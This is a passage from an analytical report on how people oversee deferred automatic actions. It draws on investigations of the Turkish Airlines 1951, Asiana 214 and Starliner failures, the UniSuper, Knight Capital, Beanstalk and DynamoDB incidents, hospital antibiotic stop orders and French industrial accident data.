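The speed display was also briefly misleading. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the indications pilots typically use to judge an approach were deceptive in this case because they did not show how quickly the speed was falling. A pilot who checked the speed once, at 500 feet, would have seen the right number, and would have needed a second glance, or attention to the idle thrust and the rate of descent, to notice the problem.

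The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it. It made 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), two to Boeing and four to Asiana. They included a special review of how the 777's automation controls speed, work on better low-energy warnings, and more manual flying for Asiana's pilots.

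### Starliner: a sequence tied to the wrong clock

Both of these crews could have acted if they had understood a display in front of them. The supervisors of Boeing's Starliner capsule were on the ground and could not immediately correct the problem when they discovered it. Starliner flew its first orbital test, without a crew, in December 2019. After separating from its rocket, it should have fired its thrusters to set a course for the International Space Station. The capsule used a mission timer to trigger this and other manoeuvres.

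NASA traced the failure to a coding error. Starliner copied the time from the rocket before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, in which the rocket sets the correct time. Starliner's timer was therefore about 11 hours wrong, and the spacecraft ran the steps for another stage of the mission. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the error stopped the guidance software from calculating the burn that would have put the capsule into its intended orbit. Controllers tried to command the burn themselves, but gaps in communication delayed their commands. Starliner used too much propellant in the meantime and never reached the station.

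The communication gaps increased S, the time needed to stop or correct an action, in the formula for the usable window. When the burn failed to happen, little or no window was left. There was a better opportunity earlier, because the wrong time was already in the spacecraft before lift-off. Comparing it with the launch clock could have exposed the error while every later step was still pending. A Boeing official told reporters that more complete testing could have found the error, Aerospace America reported. The joint NASA and Boeing review that followed also called for more combined hardware and software testing, including full mission rehearsals.

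After the timer error, engineers from NASA and Boeing reviewed other parts of the same flight in which faulty code could do damage. They found another error in the software for discarding the service module, the section that the capsule sheds before re-entry, and corrected it during the mission. The faulty sequence had been pending since launch, but nobody had noticed it before this review. The review caught the error because the engineers examined the instructions themselves. Telemetry would not have revealed an error in a step that the spacecraft had yet to reach.

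### The Cambrian line: a screen with the wrong information

Closer monitoring might in principle have changed the outcome of the three flights, but it would not have helped the signallers on the Cambrian line in Wales in October 2017. Trains there receive their speed limits by radio and show them on a display in the cab. Staff can add temporary speed restrictions, which the signalling computer should then send to every approaching train. Each restriction is a deferred action that stays ready to take effect until somebody removes it.

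One evening the signalling computer restarted automatically and did not reload the temporary speed restrictions. The next morning trains ran without them, although the screens in the control centre showed them as applied. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the temporary limit of 30 km/h was meant to give people using the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. The fault was discovered because a driver reported a problem with the information on his cab display.

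This case is at the edge of the subject because the indicator showed a false state, so the failure did not depend on inattention. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the designers had intended a check of the screen after a restart to be an independent safeguard, but the check was not independent because the screen did not reflect what the computer was sending. The driver could catch the fault because his information came from the receiving end of the link.

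The investigators' recommendations therefore concerned how the railway specifies, tests and approves safety-critical software, more than how signallers monitor it. For deferred actions, a list of pending items needs to come from the component that will carry them out, because a list of what somebody requested can remain unchanged after that component no longer holds them.

### What a reconstruction leaves out

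These investigations provide strong evidence of how the accidents happened and in what order. The Dutch board established which altimeter fed which computer, when the levers moved and how long each display was visible. It also tested the equipment extensively but found no single cause for the reading of −8 feet.

It is harder to tell from an accident how often a fault occurs, but the Dutch report gives some idea of how many faults go unreported. Data from the crashed aircraft contained wrong radio heights on 148 of its previous 1,143 flights, or about 13%, and pilots had reported only a few of them. Another airline had four reports of autopilots disconnecting because of a wrong height, and found 17 more unreported cases when it searched its flight data after the accident.

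Boeing had received only twelve reports of early retard flare between 1999 and July 2009, some of them after the crash. Its assessment of the risk relied partly on such reports, so the problem looked smaller when crews caught the fault but didn't report it. The board also questioned the usual practice of dividing failures by total flying hours. Because retard flare can engage wrongly only during an approach, the board suggested calculating the risk over that much shorter time.

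The report describes six other flights on which the mode engaged too early and the crew landed safely. In five of them the pilots intervened within ten seconds. This is weak evidence that the annunciator usually works, because on four of those five flights the pilots seem to have responded to other cues. On three, both autopilots had disconnected, and on the fourth, the first officer had his hand on the levers and felt them move. Four of the six flights also took place after Boeing had warned airlines about the fault, so their crews may have been unusually alert.

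The sixth flight most closely matches the accident. The day before the crash, the same aircraft was approaching Damascus with one autopilot engaged, slowing from 209 knots towards a selected 155. The crew would again have expected idle thrust. Retard flare stayed active for 94 seconds, and the speed was 16 knots too low at 1,400 feet before the levers moved forward. The crew later switched the autothrottle back on, and it closed the levers again. They landed safely and did not enter the event in the aircraft's log. The crew near Amsterdam missed the annunciation for about as long, but by then they were below 500 feet.

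### Indicators in hindsight

The Dutch report warns against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge earlier decisions by an outcome nobody knew at the time. Once people know that a flight ended badly, they assume bad decisions led to it and look for them. To avoid this, the board examined what the pilots said and did in the order it happened.

Hindsight distorts how people judge indicators as well as decisions. People reading about the crash know that the engines should not have been at idle, so RETARD looks like a warning to them. The crew saw a change in one small part of a display just after they had selected a new mode, when they expected the display to change. A table of missed indicators adds to the distortion because it leaves out the other demands on the crew's attention. During the same 100 seconds, the crew spoke to the tower, set the go-around altitude, extended the flaps, selected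 a new speed, moved the speed brake lever in and out of its armed position several times and went through a checklist.

It is fairer to judge an indicator by how often it also appears on flights that end safely. On this aircraft, the altimeter had been wrong on about one flight in eight without causing an accident. The board did not know whether the pilots were familiar with the fault, but if they were, they had some reason to treat it as a nuisance. Idle thrust and unfinished checklists were not rare either. The board cites Flight Safety Foundation research that found many crews landed from approaches that did not meet the formal criteria.

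Some criticisms of a crew do not depend on hindsight, because they apply rules that existed before the flight. Turkish Airlines already required a go-around if an approach in poor visibility was not stable at 1,000 feet. Flight TK1951 was too fast, with its engines at idle, its flaps not fully extended and its checklist incomplete.

### Did the crews fail, or did the design?

That rule is central to the case against the crew. A pilot does not need to understand the autothrottle to abandon an unstable approach or to notice that the aircraft is too slow. The American team in the Dutch investigation argued that the point at which the speed fell below the selected value was clear, that several displays then showed this, and that all pilots learn to monitor airspeed. The team also said that Boeing's training manual tells pilots to use less automation when it behaves unexpectedly. The crew knew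 about an altimeter fault and had seen an amber speed brake light, for which there was a published procedure, but discussed neither in any depth. James Albright, who writes accident case studies for pilots, complains that the Dutch investigators mentioned the crew "as if they were bystanders to the crash".

Boeing's own reasoning supports the case against the design. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which retard flare had engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. The company was therefore relying on crews to notice a known fault without telling them it existed. The indicator was one word, which appeared when the fault's effect looked normal. Three qualified pilots missed it near Amsterdam, and three others missed HOLD at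 San Francisco. Such similar failures by separate crews make individual carelessness a less convincing explanation.

According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, a 2020 New York Times investigation claimed that the Dutch report left out or played down criticism of Boeing after pressure from the company and American officials. The published comments on the draft show that some criticism was softened. The draft stated that the altimeter system did not meet all American certification requirements, and that Boeing and the FAA "could and should" have recognised the danger. The final conclusions omit the first finding and say only "could" in the second. However, the report's analysis still says that Boeing should have seen a safety problem in 2004, and the board printed the American objections beside its replies. The changes are consistent with either pressure or ordinary correction.

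American investigators discussed both the crew's reliance on automation and the need for good design after Asiana 214. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes the acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew relied too much on automation they did not fully understand. In a press release that A Life Aloft (2014) reposted on a pilots' forum, he also said that good design means "minimizing surprises and uncertainties". The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) lost much of this balance. It opens by saying that the pilots inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle. The throttle was still on, but in a mode that left the speed to the pilots, which is much harder to notice than a throttle that is off.

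In the TK1951 approach, the design argument is stronger for the first 75 seconds, when the only direct sign of the wrong mode was a word whose significance the pilots had never learned. The monitoring argument is stronger from 1,000 feet down, where the go-around rule applied, and especially in the last 24 seconds, when the speed itself was wrong. Even then, all three pilots were distracted and missed a visual signal. The Dutch board wanted regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning, which would leave pilots responsible for the speed but alert them even if none of them was looking at the right part of the display.

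## Incident reports from computing and finance

An airliner always has somebody in the cockpit while an automatic action is pending, even if that person is looking elsewhere, but large computing services often have no equivalent of a crew. Programs make routine changes day and night, and staff may learn of a bad one only when a message arrives or a customer complains. The wait before a deferred action can also be much longer than a flight, and at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, it lasted about a year.

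### UniSuper: a deletion nobody had requested

In March 2024 the fund had more than 647,000 members and over $135 billion invested, by UniSuper's own figures (2024). It used several private clouds from Google, each a set of servers, storage and network connections for a single customer, to replace two data centres in Melbourne. In *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google Cloud described how it came to delete one of them:

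1. In early 2023, Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool, because UniSuper had specific requirements for the placement of its capacity.
2. They left one field blank. The system then assigned a fixed term of one year, a default that Google says was unknown at the time.
3. After the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud automatically.

UniSuper received no warning because Google notified customers only before deletions they had requested, and UniSuper had not requested this one. A notice may catch a mistake in a requested deletion, but it is more important when the customer made no request and may have no other way of finding out.

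Google Cloud's manual page *gcloud vmware private-clouds delete* describes a customer command that delays deletion by three hours by default, during which another command can restore the private cloud. Compton (2024), in *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?*, quotes documentation showing that a private cloud awaiting deletion is marked with the time after which it can't be restored. He also reports a reader's observation that Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud services, fixed this delay at zero. Google did not say whether any delay applied when UniSuper's term ran out. Without a notice, a three-hour delay would have helped only if somebody had happened to look in that time.

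UniSuper told its members about the disruption on 2 May 2024. According to UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), members could log in again from midday on 9 May, most online services were back by 13 May, and the last, the retirement calculators, returned on 15 May. Pension payments and investment continued throughout. The teams rebuilt the systems from backups held with another provider and in a separate Google storage service that the deletion had not affected.

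UniSuper had also kept duplicates in what its joint statement with Google called two geographies, but the deletion removed both. Google later clarified that these were two zones of one private cloud in a single region. The duplicates could protect UniSuper if equipment failed in one zone, but both had the private cloud's expiry date.

Google announced three fixes:

- It withdrew the internal tool. Customers now control this kind of set-up themselves through the ordinary interface.
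- It searched its database and manually reviewed every private cloud of this type for the same risk.
- It corrected the behaviour that had marked such private clouds for deletion.

The database search suggests that Google could have found the one-year term at any time while the deletion was pending, if anyone had had a reason to look. The fixes remove the known cause, but Google did not say that it now sends a notice before every deletion. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that customers who configure their own private clouds would receive a warning.

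### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the market opened

Staff at the American broker Knight Capital received many messages before its trading software failed on 1 August 2012. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

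The fault was in a program that took each customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until they had filled it. It developed over nine years:

| Date | What Knight did |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full, and did not retest the function |
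| From 27 July 2012 | Installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg; a technician missed one of eight servers |
| 1 August 2012 | Received orders carrying the flag on the programme's first day |

Seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders after the parent order was filled. The flag's meaning now depended on which server received it, making it the kind of ambiguous input that Leveson and colleagues list as a source of mode confusion.

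The first signs appeared at about 8:01 a.m., when the program processed some pre-market orders. An internal system began sending automatic emails that named the order-routing program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the market's opening at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

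The SEC considers that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring. Knight had enough time to act, since 89 minutes passed between the first email and the market opening. But a reader might not have understood the emails. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so a message that it was disabled could easily have seemed reassuring. The useful clue was that a server was still trying to use it. The SEC does not say how many automatic emails the group received on a normal day, which would help to judge how much these 97 stood out.

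In about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost over $460 million.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. While the program was still trading, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made matters worse, because those servers still had Power Peg and began running it.

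### Was the Knight fault a deferred action?

From the moment of the faulty installation, the eighth server would run Power Peg whenever a flagged order arrived, without any further command from Knight's staff. The exchange had already announced when its programme would begin. Somebody could have found and removed the fault before then, and there were indicators of it during the last hour and a half. In these respects the server resembled the autothrottle near Amsterdam, which was ready to act on a false height reading before anybody knew the reading was false.

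However, nobody at Knight had decided that the server should do this, and no schedule or queue contained an entry for it. If every dormant fault counted as a deferred action, the term would cover most software errors. The 212 customer orders fit the definition better, because Knight was holding them for the opening auction. But they were legitimate, so a supervisor who reviewed every one would have found nothing wrong.

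Knight is therefore a borderline case. It is good evidence about messages that reach people with no duty to act on them, but poor evidence for keeping a list of pending actions, because the list would have shown the harmless orders and not the fault that multiplied them. A second person checking the installation would have had a better chance of catching the fault, as the SEC points out.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to generate automatic price quotes on Monday morning. The firm limited that system's hours and added the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised the response as too narrow, because Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders and had no way to test whether they were relying on stale data.

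### Beanstalk: a proposal that everyone could read

The supervisors of Beanstalk, a financial program on the Ethereum blockchain, looked at the warning they received. Beanstalk issued a digital coin called the Bean, which was meant to stay worth one US dollar. People who deposited certain assets could vote to change the program. An emergency procedure allowed a proposal with two-thirds of the votes to take effect after 24 hours.

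Beanstalk published notes and a transcript of a meeting held on 17 April 2022, the day an attacker used its proposal procedure to empty it. A few days earlier, the attacker had deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to earn the right to make proposals, and on 16 April the attacker submitted two. Just over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, of about $1 billion. The attacker used the money to buy enough voting rights to pass a proposal that transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.

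Both proposals were public for the whole day, and the three founders saw them. They found it odd that these were the first proposals their development group had not known about in advance. One appeared to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, and the other looked like an accidental duplicate. "Frankly, we didn't think much of it," they said, according to the notes. The founders had designed the voting system to withstand attacks and believed it did.

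Anyone reviewing the proposal may not have been able to read the harmful part. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the proposal gave an address that the attacker had calculated in advance, and the attacker placed the malicious code there only in the final transaction. The public record would then have shown that a proposal existed but not what it would do. The missing code was still a reason to object, because nobody could review it before it was there.

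Anyone could see the proposal during the 24 hours, but they also had no warning that it would pass. Many similar organisations count only votes held before voting began. Beanstalk counted votes acquired seconds earlier, so the attacker gained a majority and used it in the same transaction.

After the attack, Beanstalk's founders used their owner privileges to pause the program and remove its voting system. They could presumably have done this a day earlier if they had understood the proposal. Beanstalk is an imperfect example of a deferred action because the attacker sent a final command to carry out the proposal, but the founders and depositors still faced the same choice as under management by exception.

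Accounts of the loss vary. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on organisations governed this way, put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development group, puts the theft at about $77 million in assets other than Beans. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* reports that the attacker took the full $182 million, which is probably a mistake. The founders explained at the meeting that the $182 million also included the value of the Beans. The remaining $105 million or so is value that the depositors lost but the attacker did not gain.

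Public notice can work when somebody reads it and raises the alarm. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attack on another organisation, Indexed Finance, in November 2023. An attacker bought voting rights and proposed taking control of the remaining funds. One of the founders called on users to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days later, another attacker tried the same thing with more votes. The community had prepared a proposal that would have locked the funds permanently, and this threat helped it settle for a payment of about $10,000. The researchers attribute the outcome to luck and unorthodox proposals, so it is not strong evidence for relying on volunteers.

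A survey of 28 incidents found that most involved human and economic weaknesses, while professional audits focused on code. Beanstalk had been audited, and its founders said the audit covered the emergency procedure.

### DynamoDB: a check that went out of date

Beanstalk's founders had a day, which was long enough to read a proposal, even if they misjudged it. In Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, the last two steps came too close together for anyone to intervene between them.

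The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many of Amazon's other services depend. Customers' programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. The addresses change constantly as Amazon adds equipment, moves traffic or avoids faults, so the company automates the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes a planner, which regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and enactors, which put the plans into effect. Amazon runs three copies of the enactor so that the work can continue if one fails.

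Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The sequence below combines both accounts and uses some of Howard's invented plan numbers. A and B are two of the enactors.

1. A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan already in use. It is, so A starts applying it to each of the names that customers use for DynamoDB.
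2. Only one enactor at a time may update a name. Another enactor gets there before A several times in a row, and A waits longer and falls behind.
3. Meanwhile, the planner produces many newer plans. B applies plan 145 to every name and starts deleting plans that are much older than 145.
4. A finally gets its turn at the main name for the region. It replaces plan 145 with plan 110, relying on the check it made in step 1.
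5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age. The plan is now in use, so all the addresses for the main name disappear with it.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The result of A's check was correct at first but wrong by the time A used it. Programmers usually prevent this by revalidating, which here means comparing the plans again at the moment of the update.

Howard explained that each enactor began an update by confirming that it still had permission to change the name, and the whole update failed if it didn't. The enactor did not check whether the change was still wanted. Similarly, the clean-up selected plans by age without checking whether they were in use, and it deleted one that was. Either missing check, made at the right moment, would have prevented the outage.

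Amazon's engineers had considered that an enactor might apply an old plan, and accepted this because another enactor would soon apply a newer one. They had not expected a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it immediately. After the deletion, the enactors could not apply a newer plan until engineers repaired the records by hand. Every update saved a link to the previous plan so that staff could return to it, and the software could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed.

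| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 p.m. | The addresses disappear and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 20 October, 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the records |
| 2:40 a.m. | Customers can connect again as old directory entries expire |
| 2:20 p.m. | The wider disruption ends |

Most of the remaining disruption came from other automatic systems catching up. For example, settings for new servers arrived slowly, so health checks failed on working equipment. An automatic mechanism then took some of that equipment out of service, and engineers switched the mechanism off at 9:36 a.m.

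### Why nobody was checking the plans

DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so Amazon cannot have a person approve every change. Waiting for approval would also prolong some failures, such as when part of a data centre is failing and the company wants to move traffic away at once. Each step in October was routine on its own, and an approver would probably have agreed to delete a very old plan.

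Staff might still have been able to notice the problem earlier. Enactor A fell behind over several attempts, and an alarm for any enactor working from an old plan could have given them some warning. AWS says only that the delays were unusually high, so it is hard to judge whether anyone would have had time to respond.

In his talk, Howard said that most new plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic, which did not need to happen quickly. With fewer plans, the fault would never have come to light. He discussed sending routine changes through a slow channel, where they could take hours, and keeping a fast one for emergencies. That would allow time for more careful checks on most changes. But he objected that an emergency channel might not work when needed if nobody used it every day. The absence of human checks was therefore partly a design choice and not only a consequence of scale.

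Amazon first switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide, which was safe for a while because the existing addresses kept working without them. It had tested a fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October. It also promised further protection against incorrect plans, a limit on how much equipment one load balancer can remove during such a failure, and better tests of recovery. In the longer term, DynamoDB's engineers are dividing the service into smaller units with separate DNS management, so that one bad update affects fewer customers.

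To test the correction, the team built a mathematical model of the update process, similar in purpose to Rushby's models of autopilots. The model showed that the original design was sound and that later changes to the software had introduced the fault. A model built at the start would therefore not have revealed the fault unless the team had kept comparing it with the software in use.

### The four cases side by side

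| Case | Trigger | Time pending | Indicator | Intended reader | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSuper | End of a default term | About a year | Term held in Google's system; no notice | Nobody | A notice before every deletion, or a tool that rejected the blank field |
| Knight Capital | Flagged order reaching the eighth server | Up to five days, with emails for the last 89 minutes | 97 automatic emails | A group of staff with no duty to respond | A second check of the installation, or treating the emails as alarms |
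| Beanstalk | 24 hours and a two-thirds vote | About a day | Public proposal, possibly without its code | Any voter, but nobody in particular | Counting only votes held in advance, or pausing the program |
| DynamoDB | Old plan getting its turn, then the clean-up | Length of the delay not published; almost nothing between the last two steps | No published sign of an enactor using an old plan | Nobody | Comparing the plans again at the update, or sparing any plan in use |

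More time did not lead to better oversight, since UniSuper's deletion was pending for the longest and nobody noticed it. The cases also call for different remedies. A notice to UniSuper would very likely have been enough, because the danger of losing its main systems would have been obvious. Another message would have done little for Knight unless somebody had been responsible for reading it. For DynamoDB, only an automatic check could have worked between the last two steps.

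The last column relies on hindsight, as do the lists of missed displays in accident reports. Before August 2012, Knight would have had to pick out a second check of the installation from among many precautions that seemed just as useful.

### What company post-mortems leave out

Aviation has independent investigators who can demand evidence and publish findings that a manufacturer disputes. For most cloud computing failures, outsiders rely on the responsible company's own account. (Money's *UniSuper members regain access to accounts* notes that the Australian financial regulator told reporters it was monitoring the UniSuper outage.) A company's post-mortem usually explains the technical cause better than anyone else could, but often includes little about what staff saw and did.

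Amazon published its written summary three days after the outage. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely Orosz compares this favourably with the four months Amazon took after a similar event in 2023, but he still asks why one enactor had slowed down, why the clean-up deleted the records and whether this had happened before. The later talk answered the first two questions. Howard also acknowledged that some of the summary's wording, such as "unusual delays", had been too ambiguous.

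Howard added facts about oversight that the summary had omitted. Hundreds of alarms went off for his team alone, and engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans had long machine-generated identifiers that tired people struggled to tell apart, and many repair tools relied on the enactors, which had failed. Howard concluded that adding an alarm after every incident can make the next large incident harder to handle. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) calls the talk the most insightful account of an outage that Amazon has made public, but says the closing lessons should have included how to design systems that are easier for staff to diagnose.

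Google disclosed the cause of the UniSuper disruption gradually. On 3 May 2024 it called the disruption an isolated incident, and on 7 May it mentioned a misconfiguration and a previously unknown software bug. It confirmed a deletion the next day but did not mention the blank field or the one-year term until 24 May, after someone outside the company had posted the main facts online. In the meantime, Compton had studied the public statements and suspected that UniSuper's own staff had made a mistake, a view he later corrected. According to iTnews, Google's other customers wanted to know whether they faced the same risk, but they could hardly check for an expiry date they did not know about.

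Google did not fully explain the dates. A one-year term that began in early 2023 should have ended before May 2024, unless "early" meant late April. The companies said in their joint statement that backups had "minimised data loss", while UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) says that no member data was lost. Both can be true if the lost data did not concern members, but neither company has said so.

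Such gaps have understandable reasons. A company writes quickly, for customers it wants to keep, and admissions about staff or known weaknesses could be used against it in court. Google ended its post-mortem by describing its cloud as the most resilient and stable in the world. Companies also make early statements before they finish their analysis. Nearly six hours after Amazon's outage began, its engineers knew that a timing fault between programs had caused it, but not exactly what the fault was. Regulators have other priorities: the SEC was looking for breaches of a rule on trading controls, so its order describes Knight's missing procedures at length but not what the recipients of the 97 emails were doing that morning.

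Published cases are also a biased sample. All four of these failures were too public or too expensive to hide. A company that finds and corrects a wrong expiry date a week early has little reason to tell anyone, so published reports rarely include successful oversight. Google reported reviewing every private cloud of the same type after the UniSuper deletion, but did not say whether it found any others with an end date that nobody had chosen.

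## Surveys and incident databases from hospitals, factories and airlines

Most small failures never lead to a published investigation, but hospital staff, factory inspectors and pilots record many of them, so researchers can count how often the same automatic change recurs. Hospital records repeatedly describe drug orders that end automatically on a set date.

### Antibiotics that stop by themselves

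An automatic stop order ends a course of medicine after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. A similar default term deleted UniSuper's private cloud, but hospitals use stop orders deliberately. Medicare guidance quoted by ECRI, a patient safety organisation, requires US hospitals to set a stopping time for drugs prescribed without a duration or number of doses. For antibiotics, the main purpose is to limit overuse, which encourages resistant bacteria.

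In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004. They interviewed staff, ran five focus groups, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They then surveyed 261 interns and residents, 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs by computer. They identified 22 ways the ordering system could contribute to medication errors and measured ten of them in the survey.

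Approval for an antibiotic usually lasted three days. On the second day, a reminder sticker went on the patient's paper chart. But the doctors ordered drugs from electronic charts, which carried no warning, so they missed the sticker and the drug stopped when the approval expired. The gap in treatment lasted until somebody noticed it, and some gaps continued indefinitely because nobody knew whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

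In the survey, 83% of the doctors had seen at least one such gap in the previous three months, and 40% saw them a few times a week or more. According to the paper's abstract, three quarters of the doctors observed each kind of error risk and these occurred at least weekly, which is more than the paper's table supports. These figures count doctors who saw gaps, and several doctors may have seen the same gap. Carolyn Clancy, then head of the US government's health research agency, pointed out in *Patient Safety/Quality* that the study covered one hospital and one product. The product was already old, with mostly monochrome screens.

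Several of the other risks also involve orders that wait:

- A doctor asks for a drug or test "tomorrow" at 7 a.m., but the intern enters the order after midnight. The computer then schedules it a day late.
- A hospital postpones a procedure, but the drugs that go with it stay on order because nothing links the two. Revalidation would catch this.
- A surgeon's orders for after an operation stay suspended until a nurse activates them. A doctor then has to reactivate each drug separately, and surgical residents sometimes forgot.

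Staff can miss a scheduling error despite many chances to correct it. AHRQ PSNet, a collection of cases for teaching patient safety, describes an elderly man with a serious bile duct infection whose antibiotics were scheduled for 24 hours after his admission. Nurses from two shifts looked after him, and none questioned the delay.

### When an unnoticed stop is the right one

Later studies give a better idea of how often an automatic stop is a mistake. *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital programme in which pharmacists reviewed orders for antimicrobial drugs that were about to stop automatically. Over 13 months the pharmacists intervened 401 times, and 295 (74%) of the interventions led to a new order. Without the interventions, many of those patients would probably have missed treatment.

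The programme also taught doctors to use a longer-lasting order for drugs that prevent infection. For one such drug, co-trimoxazole, the share of doses presumed missed fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. These are among the few true rates in this field, because the researchers could count the doses patients should have received. They don't show which part of the programme helped, or how many of the remaining missed doses were related to stop orders.

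Stop orders can also work as intended. A children's hospital in Toronto introduced a 72-hour stop date for two powerful antibiotics in 2017. The share of courses longer than 72 hours then fell from 44% to 38%, according to *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy* (Dash, Huynh and colleagues, 2026).

However, the usual measures of success can hide accidental stops. In their follow-up, Dash and colleagues counted the days on which a patient received at least one dose, and treated any interruption of 24 hours or more as the start of a new course. These figures might not show a lapse of a few hours, and they would record a long course with a full-day lapse as two shorter ones, which looks like the intended result. *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* (Oliver, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) measured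 length of stay, length of treatment, readmissions and one type of bowel infection, none of which directly counts treatment that stopped by mistake.

Some hospitals deliberately let drug orders expire without warning. *Stop in Time*, a review of antibiotic use in newborns, describes an automatic stop for babies in their first week. Doctors received no alert that an order was expiring and had to write a new one to continue treatment. Exposure to antibiotics fell, and adverse events did not increase. The design relied on infection being uncommon at that age, so stopping was usually right. An unannounced stop would be dangerous for a patient who needs co-trimoxazole for months.

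A hospital can also put the notice where doctors will see it. At Floyd, an American hospital, drugs due for renewal move to the top of the patient's medication list, and an alert appears when somebody opens the chart during the last 48 hours. This solves the problem of the paper sticker if a doctor who can renew the drug opens the chart in time.

### Pumps that change rate

Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a vein, can also change their delivery rate when a programmed amount runs out. Many drop to a very slow rate that only keeps the vein open. If the bag holds a drug that supports blood pressure, this drop could affect the patient within minutes. When two bags are connected, a pump may finish the second and return to the rate that someone set, perhaps hours earlier, for the first.

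A nurse can calculate when a pump will make its automatic change. For example, a pump set to deliver 100 millilitres at 50 millilitres an hour will finish in two hours. But the nurse has to do this for every pump, and again whenever somebody changes a rate. If the automatic change harms a patient, the incident report may record only that the drug ran at the wrong rate, which would also describe a typing error.

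*Characterization of Interventions to Reduce the Frequency of Critical Medication Doses Missed* describes electronic drug records that show doses as "held" instead of due while patients move between wards. Nurses who look for overdue doses may then find none.

### Accidents in French factories

Researchers in the hospital studies examined a particular system, while analysts using accident databases start from the damage and look for its causes. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* uses ARIA, a national database of industrial accidents, and covers events up to the end of 2012. Its analysts searched for keywords about automated control, read the summaries and kept 325 accidents. In 50 of these the problem was too little automation, and in the other 275 the control system or the people supervising it had failed.

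The analysts attributed 173 of the 275 accidents (63%) to monitoring errors and the other 102 to failed or faulty components. They divided the monitoring errors into four types:

| Type | What went wrong | Share of monitoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The operator did not receive or notice the information | About half |
| Interpretation | The operator saw it but misunderstood the state of the process | Over a quarter |
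| Decision | The operator understood but chose the wrong response | Small |
| Execution | The operator chose correctly but made a slip or forgot a step | Smallest |

In nearly 80% of the perception errors, the operator lacked the necessary information because a sensor or display had failed or the designers had never provided one. Closer attention to the screens would therefore probably not have helped in about 70 of the 173 monitoring errors, or two in five.

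Sometimes nobody was in the control room to notice a change. The ministry cites a 2002 British survey of 107 automated sites, which found that 37% of control rooms were not permanently staffed. In 90% of the permanently staffed rooms, the operator was often away doing other work.

ARIA's categories do not separate pending actions from other events, but some of its cases clearly involve them:

- At a power plant in 2009, an automatic transfer of fuel oil should have stopped when the tanks were full. An operator had overridden the high-level alarms, so it continued. A watchman found the overflow seven hours after the transfer began.
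- At a chemical plant in 2006, staff disconnected a faulty pressure sensor. The control system responded by opening a steam valve, and a boiler tube heated from 24°C to 120°C in half an hour.
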